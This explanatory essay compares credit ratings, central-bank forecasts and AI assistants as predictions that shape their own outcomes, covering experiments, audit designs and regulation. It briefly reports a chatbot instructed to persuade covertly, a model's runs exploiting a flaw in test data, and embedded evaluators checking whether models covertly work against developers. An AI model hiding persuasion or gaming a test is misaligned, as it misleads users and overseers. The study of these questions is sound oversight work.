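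Ordinary investors' reactions to AI forecasts seem to depend on what they think of the technology. In one experiment, researchers showed 1,800 Americans the same Goldman Sachs outlook for the stock market, attributing it to the bank's analysts, to analysts using an AI model, or to an AI model alone. People who knew more about AI responded more strongly to the AI forecasts, and those who thought the model was complex were less likely to revise their expectations. There is much less public evidence that officials act on AI forecasts.

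### An experiment on search results

Performative power is the largest average change a predictor can cause in a population. The first direct estimate of it came from search engines, which rank pages by their predicted usefulness to the user. Hardt and colleagues had earlier made an indirect estimate from existing data on search advertising. Showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second brought 0.0048 more clicks per display, an increase of 21% on the second slot's usual rate.

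Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment without Google's cooperation. They wrote a browser extension that 85 volunteers used between September 2023 and January 2024. Each time a volunteer searched on Google or Bing, the extension briefly hid the results page, then displayed it in a randomly chosen arrangement. It could reorder or hide items but never added any. The researchers recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google, and used about 46,000 of them.

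For each search, let the outcome be 1 if the user clicks the result Google ranked first and 0 otherwise. Google could swap its first two results, so the average effect of that swap is a lower bound on its performative power. The first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down to second, a drop of 19 percentage points, or 44% of its clicks. Moving it to third place reduced its share by 27 points.

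Advertisements and shopping boxes increased the effect. On searches where Google would normally show a shopping box, the first result got 66% fewer clicks when the researchers ranked it second on a page with advertisements and boxes than when they ranked it first on a page without them.

They then applied this to a competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison sites in its results while promoting its own service. Suppose a rival gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of those arrive while it ranks first or second, and such a demotion reduces its clicks by about 53% on average. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

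The 30% figure is only illustrative. The 66% figure it builds on comes from about 3% of the recorded events, and the volunteers were people the researchers had contacted personally. The effect of moving a result down two places is better supported, because the Commission had found a similar effect in British data.

On average, whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. If a company judged its ranking by clicks, the data would therefore seem to confirm almost any of these rankings, much as a rating agency's record can look perfect whether or not its ratings cause defaults. Google's ranking still contained real information, because its original first result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were moved there.

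### Experiments with assistants

An assistant can influence people through both what it writes and the order of its suggestions. Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a participant choosing at random would pick one of these 20% of the time. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models, and the results did not differ significantly between models.

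| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

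Salvi and colleagues studied a chatbot that tried to persuade participants to choose sponsored books. Without a warning, fewer than one in four participants noticed any bias. Labels are the usual remedy for hidden advertising, but the warning and labels did not significantly reduce the number of people who chose a sponsored book. Anyone who noticed no bias received an accuracy score of zero, and Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may have been less accurate than the labels should have made them because they did not count an openly sponsored recommendation as bias.

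The neutral and persuasive chatbots had the same interface but differed in an instruction that users never saw. That instruction moved 34 out of every 100 participants to a sponsored book. For this task and these participants, 34 percentage points is therefore a lower bound on the performative power of whoever writes the instructions. It does not measure what today's assistants do, because the researchers told the models to persuade. But providers have a commercial reason to try something similar. OpenAI reported that its first advertising trial had reached annualised revenue of more than $100 million in under six weeks.

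Position had little effect in this experiment, although it had a large effect on search clicks. Clicking a link takes almost no effort and is easy to undo, while people choosing a book probably read the descriptions. Google's users have also learned that the first result is usually the most relevant.

Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and about a third kept the book whichever system they had used. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points among those who had used a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 points for the search engine. So most people who had kept their book still kept it after the disclosure. That may mean the chatbot did them little harm, but it also means a provider could not detect the influence from complaints or returned purchases.

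Assistants can also shift opinions when nobody has told them to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with a model about the merits of feminism. The model argued for one side in two of the three conditions. In the third it was not told to take a side, and opinions still moved toward feminism. Everyone in the trial talked to the model, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the subject.

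Experiments that record only decisions can miss part of an assistant's effect. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) points out that a user may reach the same decision after reading an AI's answer but feel more or less confident about it. That change in confidence may affect later decisions, for example if a more confident investor holds on to a losing share for longer.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts of interest rates

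None of these experiments tests whether AI forecasts can change the economic outcomes they predict. *AI-based forecasting and market expectations* (Beretta, Dianova and colleagues, 2025) presents a conceptual model of how AI tools that anyone can use could shape expectations of monetary policy and make their own forecasts self-fulfilling. It does not measure whether this has happened. The paper also discusses eight strategies that central banks could adopt in response.

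An invented example shows how strong such a loop would have to be. Suppose a central bank would set its rate at 3% if it considered only the economy, and a popular assistant predicts 4%. Half of investors adopt the assistant's number and the rest expect 3%, so the market expects 3.5%. The bank does not want to unsettle markets, so it moves 40% of the way from its own view to the market's and sets the rate at 3.2%. In general, if s is the share of investors who follow the assistant, a is how far the bank gives way and f is the forecast, then

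rate = 3% + s × a × (f − 3%).

Here s × a is 0.2, so the forecast pulls the rate a fifth of the way towards itself and is still wrong by 0.8 points. If the assistant corrected its forecast to 3.2%, the next rate would be 3.04%, and further corrections would bring it back to 3%. Every forecast would come true only if s and a were both 1. Real central banks have mandates to control inflation, which should keep a well below 1. A forecast of higher rates can also be partly self-defeating, as with the dot plot.

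The pull could be much stronger in a financial market, where expectations directly determine demand. *Machine Spirits* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models advise pension funds by forecasting a share price. Each fund can also earn 5% interest without risk, the supply of shares is fixed, and a fund buys more shares when its adviser predicts a higher price. Suppose the share in such a market pays an average dividend of 3, and its price settles at the average forecast plus the dividend, divided by 1.05. A forecast of 60 then produces a price of 60, which is what the dividends are worth at 5% interest. A forecast of 80 produces a price of about 79. The advisers would seem almost exactly right even though the share was trading nearly a third above its value, and their errors would shrink by only about 5% a round.

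### How AI predictors differ from agencies and central banks

A government and its lenders see the same rating, so either can dispute it in public. An assistant's answer goes to one user and can depend on how that user asks. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave three commercial models identical simulated market data and had them decide whether it contained a real signal for timing investments. One version of the instructions was neutral, and the other two added a sentence on what earlier research had found:

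| Model | Found a signal after a sceptical sentence | Neutral instructions | After an optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The optimistic sentence also led to more positive conclusions on data that contained no signal. Terra's numbers are less reliable than the others because some of its runs exploited a flaw in the simulated data. If assistants treat the public the same way, an investor who hopes to time the market and one who doubts it can be done may each find their view confirmed. An average over all users could then show no effect, even though the assistant had pushed many of them further in the direction they already leaned. An outside researcher who asked a neutral question would also get a different answer than either investor would.

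Central banks and agencies that rate EU governments announce most of their decisions on dates fixed in advance, but an AI company can replace a model or edit its instructions on any day without telling anyone. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, changing the instructions was enough to redirect a third of buyers. American rating agencies must also publish their rating histories, whereas someone who wants to know how an assistant's answers have changed since last year needs to have saved the old ones.

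Because a few models serve so many people, the different answers users receive can share the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 forecasting questions with known answers. The correlation between the models' errors, averaged across pairs of models, was 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the errors of people in a crowd.

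This matters because averaging forecasts works by letting independent errors cancel. If n forecasters' errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of a single forecaster's. That would be a third for three independent forecasters and 47% for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2. For three models with a correlation of 0.77 it is 85%, so a user who consults all three gains little over someone who asks one.

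Some of the correlation is unavoidable. Three excellent forecasters who all gave a coin a 50% chance of landing heads would make identical errors on every toss. Unavoidable error probably does not explain most of the 0.77 correlation, though. On the same questions, the human forecasters' average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model, so much of what the models missed was predictable. Spiro's models are now old, and newer systems that search for current information might make less similar mistakes, or more similar ones if they all rely on the same market prices.

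Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open on Metaculus when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. By early 2023 the human forecasts had moved towards the models', but the movement was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for people learning the truth. He estimated that for every 10 points by which a model's forecast differed from the human one, people moved 0.2 points towards it, with a plausible range from 0.3 points away to 0.7 points towards it. The test was too weak to detect an effect that small. The models he used also did not exist in early 2023, and Metaculus attracts skilled forecasters, who are less likely than most people to defer to a chatbot.

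The last difference is that assistants increasingly act on their own predictions. An assistant that predicts which flight a user would choose, and then books it, makes its prediction true without persuading anyone. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) adds that when a user asks an assistant to carry out a decision, the assistant's response can determine whether the action happens and what form it takes. Rijo reports that Google plans to bring agents, which carry out tasks for users, to Search.

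Ratings can also trigger automatic action, as when a fund's rules force it to sell after a downgrade. Those rules are written down, so regulators could find and remove some of them, but an agent's rule for choosing a product may not be written anywhere. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes research finding that AI shopping agents respond differently to sponsored labels and to platform endorsements. A buyer would have trouble discovering such a pattern from a single purchase.

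### Duties to measure influence

The closest existing duties are in EU law. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Google have signed, lists harmful manipulation among these risks. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, including Google Search, to assess each year how their services might harm elections, public health and other public interests.

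*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a test of manipulation in which participants divide an investment between funds after talking to an AI, while a control group reads cards that favour one of the funds. Participants can then stake a real bonus on their choice, so the test measures behaviour as well as opinion.

These duties concern manipulation and specified kinds of harm. None requires a provider to estimate how much its ordinary, honest answers change what users buy, borrow or expect. Beretta and colleagues warn that Europe's legal framework may overlook subtler risks of this kind. If an assistant gave millions of people the same honest but mistaken forecast of mortgage rates, it could affect when they borrowed and how much they paid, and its provider would have no specific obligation to find out whether it had.

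## What the cases have in common, and which rules carry over to AI

| | Rating agencies | Central banks | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Mostly the borrowers they rate | The public, through the bank's earnings | Subscribers, businesses and, increasingly, advertisers |
| Who acts automatically on the prediction? | Funds, banks and insurers whose rules refer to ratings | Some trading programs, but few laws or contracts refer to forecasts | Software agents that buy, book or trade for users |
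| Does the predictor control the outcome? | No, though a downgrade can push a weak borrower towards default | It sets its own interest rate and influences inflation | Seldom, unless an agent acts on its own prediction |
| Do rivals differ? | Somewhat, but three firms have 94% of ratings and there are signs of herding | Nobody else sets the rate, and private forecasters stay close to old official projections | Several companies compete, but their models make similar errors |
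| Who can remove it? | A regulator can cancel its registration | Governments and legislatures can replace officials or change the law | Users can leave, and EU authorities can act on breaches of the AI Act |

In all three cases, a prediction can change its own outcome, and a good record of accuracy does not show how large that effect is. The cases differ most when more than one forecast would prove accurate.

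### Who may choose between accurate forecasts

In the invented country with the threshold, choosing between the two accurate forecasts, 4% and 100%, is a policy decision even if a technician makes it. A central bank has a mandate to make such decisions, and in Britain that mandate comes from an elected minister. Rating agencies and AI companies have no comparable mandate. If rating agencies followed Manso's advice to weigh a borrower's survival, private firms would therefore be making public policy, usually while being paid by the borrower.

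Suppose thousands of depositors ask an AI assistant whether their regional bank is safe. If it answers that failure is very unlikely, they leave their money in the bank and it survives. If it answers that failure is likely, enough of them withdraw to bring the bank down. Either answer would prove correct, so training the assistant for accuracy gives its developer no reason to prefer one over the other. The assistant could instead state the condition for failure, such as that the bank can pay everyone unless more than a fifth of deposits leave within a week. That is true whether or not the bank fails. It might still start a run, because it gives depositors a reason to watch each other, but the developer would not have decided the outcome through its choice of forecast.

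A central bank can follow its mandate to pursue an inflation target and still mislead borrowers, as Australia's did. Many questions have only one accurate forecast, and one more answer usually has no measurable effect. Even then, a forecast can do harm, as it did to the firm whose default risk rose from 2% to 5%.

Other authors have compared parts of these fields. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that in macroeconomics one central forecast of the whole economy changes events, whereas a machine learning system makes separate predictions about individuals, whose reactions add up. Beretta and colleagues consider how central banks should respond to AI forecasts. The rules for agencies and central banks have not been tested in a comparable way on AI assistants, so the AI versions of these rules are inferred from evidence about bonds and interest rates.

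### Removing forced reactions

The rule with the best evidence is to cut mechanical reliance. After American insurance regulators stopped basing capital requirements for mortgage securities on credit ratings, insurers became much more likely to keep securities that had been downgraded. The AI counterpart is any law, contract or program that turns one model's output into action with no further decision. A lender might reject every applicant whom a particular model scores below a cutoff, or thousands of shopping agents might buy whatever the same model ranks first. Regulators could keep named models out of their rules and require agents to ask their users before making purchases that are large or hard to reverse.

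It is easier to prevent reliance on a predictor than to remove it later. The SEC was still deleting references to credit ratings 13 years after Congress ordered it to, while few laws yet refer to a particular AI model. Officials could find the references to ratings by searching their own rulebooks, but nobody has a list of what shopping agents tend to prefer. User approval is not a safeguard if the user approves every suggestion without reading it.

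A ban on automatic action would also leave much of the influence in place. In the example of a government with 100 equal lenders, an assistant that persuades 41 of them to leave does as much damage as a rule that forces 41 out.

### Keeping advertisers away from answers

S&P's ratings rose after it began charging the companies it rated, and the SEC later barred sales staff from taking part in rating decisions. Advertising creates a similar conflict of interest for AI assistants. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised to label them, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Anthropic said at about the same time that its assistant, Claude, would carry no advertising.

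A sponsored answer, in which the advertiser pays for a place in the recommendation, is a more serious problem than an advertisement beside it. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and labels did not significantly reduce the number of people who chose a sponsored book. That makes keeping advertising separate from recommendations look more promising than disclosing sponsorship.

Separation is hard to enforce, though, because advertisers can influence a model without anyone from the sales department speaking to its developers. If a company tries two versions of a model on its users and keeps the one that earns more, it may end up with a model that favours advertisers even if nobody intended it. A rule would have to cover the data and scores used to train and select models.

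Auditors could check the result with a before-and-after comparison like the one that exposed the effect at S&P. Suppose an assistant recommends a hotel chain in 12% of relevant conversations before the chain starts to advertise and in 18% afterwards. Over the same months, the share at a rival assistant without advertisements rises from 12% to 14%. Advertising would then account for about 4 of the 6 points of increase, if nothing else affected the two assistants differently.

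### Records, updates and corrections

A public record is useful only if someone checks that it is complete, as the gaps in one American agency's rating histories showed. AI forecasters already have a better system, because ForecastBench and Metaculus collect their forecasts before the outcome is known and then score them.

AI assistants are harder to track because their answers are private and depend on the wording of the question. An outside group could ask each assistant the same few thousand questions every week, in neutral, hopeful and sceptical wording, and keep the dated answers. The gap between the answers to the hopeful and sceptical versions would measure how far the assistant confirms what users already believe. But a company might learn to recognise the test questions, and the answers could still differ from those given to a user with a year of stored conversations. Publishing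 the method would help less than it does for ratings, because a model's method is a very large set of numbers from which a reader can learn little.

Little evidence supports the EU's calendar for sovereign ratings, and a calendar would not suit AI assistants, because someone choosing a mortgage on Monday can't wait until Friday evening for an answer. It would be more useful for a company to number each version of its assistant, counting any change to the hidden instructions as a new version, and to announce updates that noticeably change its forecasts. Researchers could then compare the versions.

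Corrections might work better for AI assistants than they did for S&P, which corrected its false French downgrade only after the market had reacted. An AI company that stores conversations knows who received a mistaken forecast and can write to them, though storing conversations reduces users' privacy. A correction sent to millions of people at once could also move prices more than the original answers, which went out one at a time. If the mistake concerns a market price, the company should send the correction while the market is closed, as rating agencies must when they change an EU government's rating.

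### Conditions attached to the number

The Reserve Bank of Australia's guidance included a condition that many borrowers never heard. An AI assistant can tell a borrower the condition and work out what it means for their household. On a variable-rate loan of A$600,000, each percentage point on the interest rate costs about A$6,000 a year. To make the borrower less dependent on a forecast, the assistant could ask whether the household could pay an extra A$16,500 a year, which was the increase for such borrowers by November 2022.

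Many users will still ask what is most likely to happen. If the assistant won't answer, they will find a source that will, as Taylor warned when the Bank of England published scenarios without a central forecast. The choice of scenarios also influences users. A borrower who sees only rises of one and two points may never consider a rise of four. A reasonable answer would give the most likely path, its probability and the cost of a much worse one. Researchers could randomly assign users different formats and test whether they remember the condition a month later.

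### Competition between assistants

Ratings became less accurate as Fitch gained market share, because issuers could choose between more agencies to rate them. People choose their own assistant, so competition is more likely to help them. But in the model by Hardt and colleagues, a monopoly's performative power is greatest when it can personalise its decisions to each user. Assistants that remember past conversations do personalise, and users find it harder to leave a company that holds their history. A right to take that history to a rival would make leaving easier.

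Competition reduces error less if rivals make the same mistakes, as the models Spiro tested tended to do. Regulators cannot order companies to disagree, but they can avoid imposing a single forecasting method, which Stellinga warned would make every rating agency wrong at the same time.

Users may also shop for forecasts, as issuers shopped for ratings, by asking several assistants and believing the most encouraging one. If the assistants' errors are correlated, this would cause less bias because their forecasts would differ less.

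### Liability for claims about the method

When Congress exposed rating agencies to lawsuits, they stopped letting issuers quote their ratings. Dimitrov and colleagues found more false warnings but no gain in accuracy. AI companies that faced damages for every wrong forecast could respond similarly, refusing financial and medical questions or attaching so many warnings that users couldn't tell serious ones from routine ones. A user who lost money would also have to prove that the assistant's answer caused the loss.

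The American penalties that succeeded concerned what S&P and Moody's had claimed about their own methods. A similar rule for AI would make a company liable for false statements about how its assistant works, such as saying that advertisers have no influence on answers when they do, or that a forecast uses current data when it does not. A court can test such claims against internal documents. But a company can avoid liability by claiming very little, so the law would have to require it to make certain statements.

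### Withholding a forecast at random

None of these rules measures influence. An audit that does so needs people who did not receive the forecast, and chance has to decide who they are. Suppose an assistant often tells users that mortgage rates will probably rise, and the auditor wants to know whether this leads more of them to fix their rate. The audit could work like this:

1. The company randomly divides consenting users who ask about mortgages into three groups.
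2. One group gets the usual forecast. Another gets a different forecast that is also within the range of respectable opinion. A third gets the same facts about loans with no forecast.
3. After 90 days the auditor compares the share of each group that has fixed its rate.

The first and third groups differ in the effect of publishing the forecast, and the second group shows how that effect changes with the number.

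The number of users needed in each group to compare two shares, p₁ and p₂, is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. If 20% of users would fix their rate without a forecast, the results are:

| Share who fix their rate after the forecast | Users needed in each group |
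|---|---|
| 25% | 1,100 |
| 21% | 25,600 |
| 20.1% | 2.5 million |

A service with a billion users could detect even the smallest of these effects, which no study of bond ratings could do. But the company doesn't see its users' mortgage contracts, so it would have to ask users about them. If one in ten replies, it needs to invite ten times as many users as the study requires. If the forecast affects who replies, the comparison will be biased.

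The same formula applies to the firm whose default risk is 2% without a published forecast and 5% with one. The agency's record cannot reveal this difference, but publishing forecasts for about 585 such firms and withholding them for another 585 probably would.

An average can hide effects in opposite directions. If the forecast leads 3% of users to fix their rate and dissuades another 3% from doing so, the groups will have the same average. The auditor should therefore name in advance the subgroups to compare, such as users who already expected a rise and users who did not. Each subgroup needs as many users as the full sample required for the overall comparison.

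Comparing individuals also misses effects on the market. If a forecast leads many people to put off buying a house, prices may fall for everyone, including people who never saw it. Assigning whole cities would capture this, but people in the same city resemble each other, so each adds less information. With 500 users per city and a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, detecting a one-point effect takes about six times as many users, or roughly 306 cities per group.

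An auditor has no comparison group for a national interest rate, so it could only vary the days on which the assistant gives a forecast. If yields normally move by about 5 basis points a day and the forecast adds 1 basis point, detecting the effect would take about 785 trading days, or about three years.

The audit also has ethical limits. The company should never invent a forecast it believes to be false or withhold a warning about serious danger, such as symptoms of a stroke or a likely fraud. Users should know that they may be in a trial and be able to decline, and an outside ethics board should approve the design and be able to stop the trial. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 690,000 people for a week to study whether moods spread. When the researchers published the result in 2014, critics objected that nobody had asked the users. Technology companies routinely give users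 different versions of a product to see which one they use more. The audit would also measure an outcome that matters to the user and give the results to someone outside the company.

Where a random trial would be wrong, auditors can look for near-ties. Hardt and colleagues suggest measuring performative power from discontinuities in how platforms display content. If an assistant names three investment funds and had scored a fourth almost as highly as the third, those two funds are nearly equal except that users saw only the third, so comparing the money that flows into each gives an estimate of the recommendation's effect. This method requires the assistant's internal scores, which outsiders don't have.

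### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

American bank regulators keep resident examiners at the largest banks, where they can see internal records that investors do not see. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited this precedent in September 2026 when he committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models.

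Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports the publication terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can make it remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

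METR staff had worked inside Anthropic since August to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check METR's conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

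METR did criticise its host in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would have had reason to leave out the second point.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own programme with METR and three other organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models.

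| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own reports, after Anthropic removes information in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, but nothing learned only in staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it |
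| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | A report on released models only, with the full version going to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings, with confidential details removed at OpenAI's request |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, through the models' internal workings | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

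Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its terms are not comparable. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge but is worth welcoming, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

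Bank examiners have almost the opposite powers to METR. They have a legal right to see a bank's records, and regulators can order the bank to change its behaviour, but the examiners' findings are normally secret. METR can publish, but it can't compel anyone to do anything, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Legal power does not guarantee results either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had.

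Some AI evaluators avoid part of the conflict of interest in issuer-paid ratings. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need fees. But AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, as METR acknowledges, and each company chooses its own evaluators. Access can create the same pressure as a fee, because an evaluator that offends a company may lose it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

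Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss to be a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its public disagreement over the warning threshold is evidence against the strongest form of Gyges's argument, but we can't tell from it what METR would do if a finding threatened a major product. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest a remedy, in which a central fund pays the evaluators and someone other than the company assigns them.

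In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra raises a more basic problem. She thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) responds to part of this by proposing that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims. The influence of ordinary forecasts should be easier to audit than the risk of losing control of a model. For example, a company could claim that its mortgage forecast changes no more than 1% of users' decisions, and a randomized trial could prove that claim wrong.

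None of the announced assessments covers that question. Transluce comes closest, because it will review OpenAI's tests for manipulation, but a forecast can change what people do without manipulating anyone. Evaluators who already have desks inside the companies could check random trials, training data and advertising records with little extra work, if their agreements allowed it.

### Speech, silence and private conversations

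Oversight of forecasts can turn into control of speech. A government that dislikes a forecast of rising unemployment could use any power it has over AI assistants to make them soften it, and the assistants of a few companies reach more people than any newspaper. The history of credit ratings gives some reason for this worry. European officials considered suspending the ratings of countries in trouble, and S&P accused the American government of suing it in revenge for a downgrade, though S&P later withdrew the accusation.

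American and European law both reduce the danger by forbidding regulators to judge a rating's substance. The same limit would suit AI. Regulators could require records, random trials and truthful statements about advertising, but have no say over the forecast. Even procedural rules need care, since a right of advance notice like the one EU governments have would give officials time to lobby an AI company in private. Courts have not settled how far the US Constitution protects a chatbot's answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

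A company worried about its influence cannot avoid it by keeping its assistant quiet, because silence also affects outcomes. A depositor who gets no answer about a bank may believe a rumour instead, and rating agencies made a similar argument against suspending ratings. Under Morris and Shin's formulas, silence is better only where the assistant knows less than its users. A company can often detect such cases because the assistant's forecasts there will score poorly.

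The comparison with ratings is weakest for private conversations. A downgrade can start a run, even among lenders who would each prefer to stay, because each lender knows the others have seen it. Someone who gets a gloomy answer from an assistant doesn't know what others were told. Private answers should therefore be less likely than public ratings to cause panics, unless people come to assume that everyone has asked the same assistant.

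Small individual trades can still add up. Suppose 10 million people ask an assistant about their savings and its answer leads 1% of them to sell $5,000 of the same asset. The sales total $500 million. That would have little effect on the market for US Treasuries, where it was about a thousandth of a day's trading in 2011. For a small company whose shares trade at $20 million a day, it is 25 days' worth of trading and could drive the share price down sharply.

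Checking private conversations also threatens the privacy that makes them useful, whereas anyone can read a rating without intruding on the borrower. Auditors can avoid most of this intrusion by using test questions, volunteers and totals for large groups. These methods will miss harm to a few people in unusual circumstances, such as someone whose ruinous plan an assistant encourages over many weeks. Complaints and lawsuits suit such cases better than rules borrowed from the bond market.
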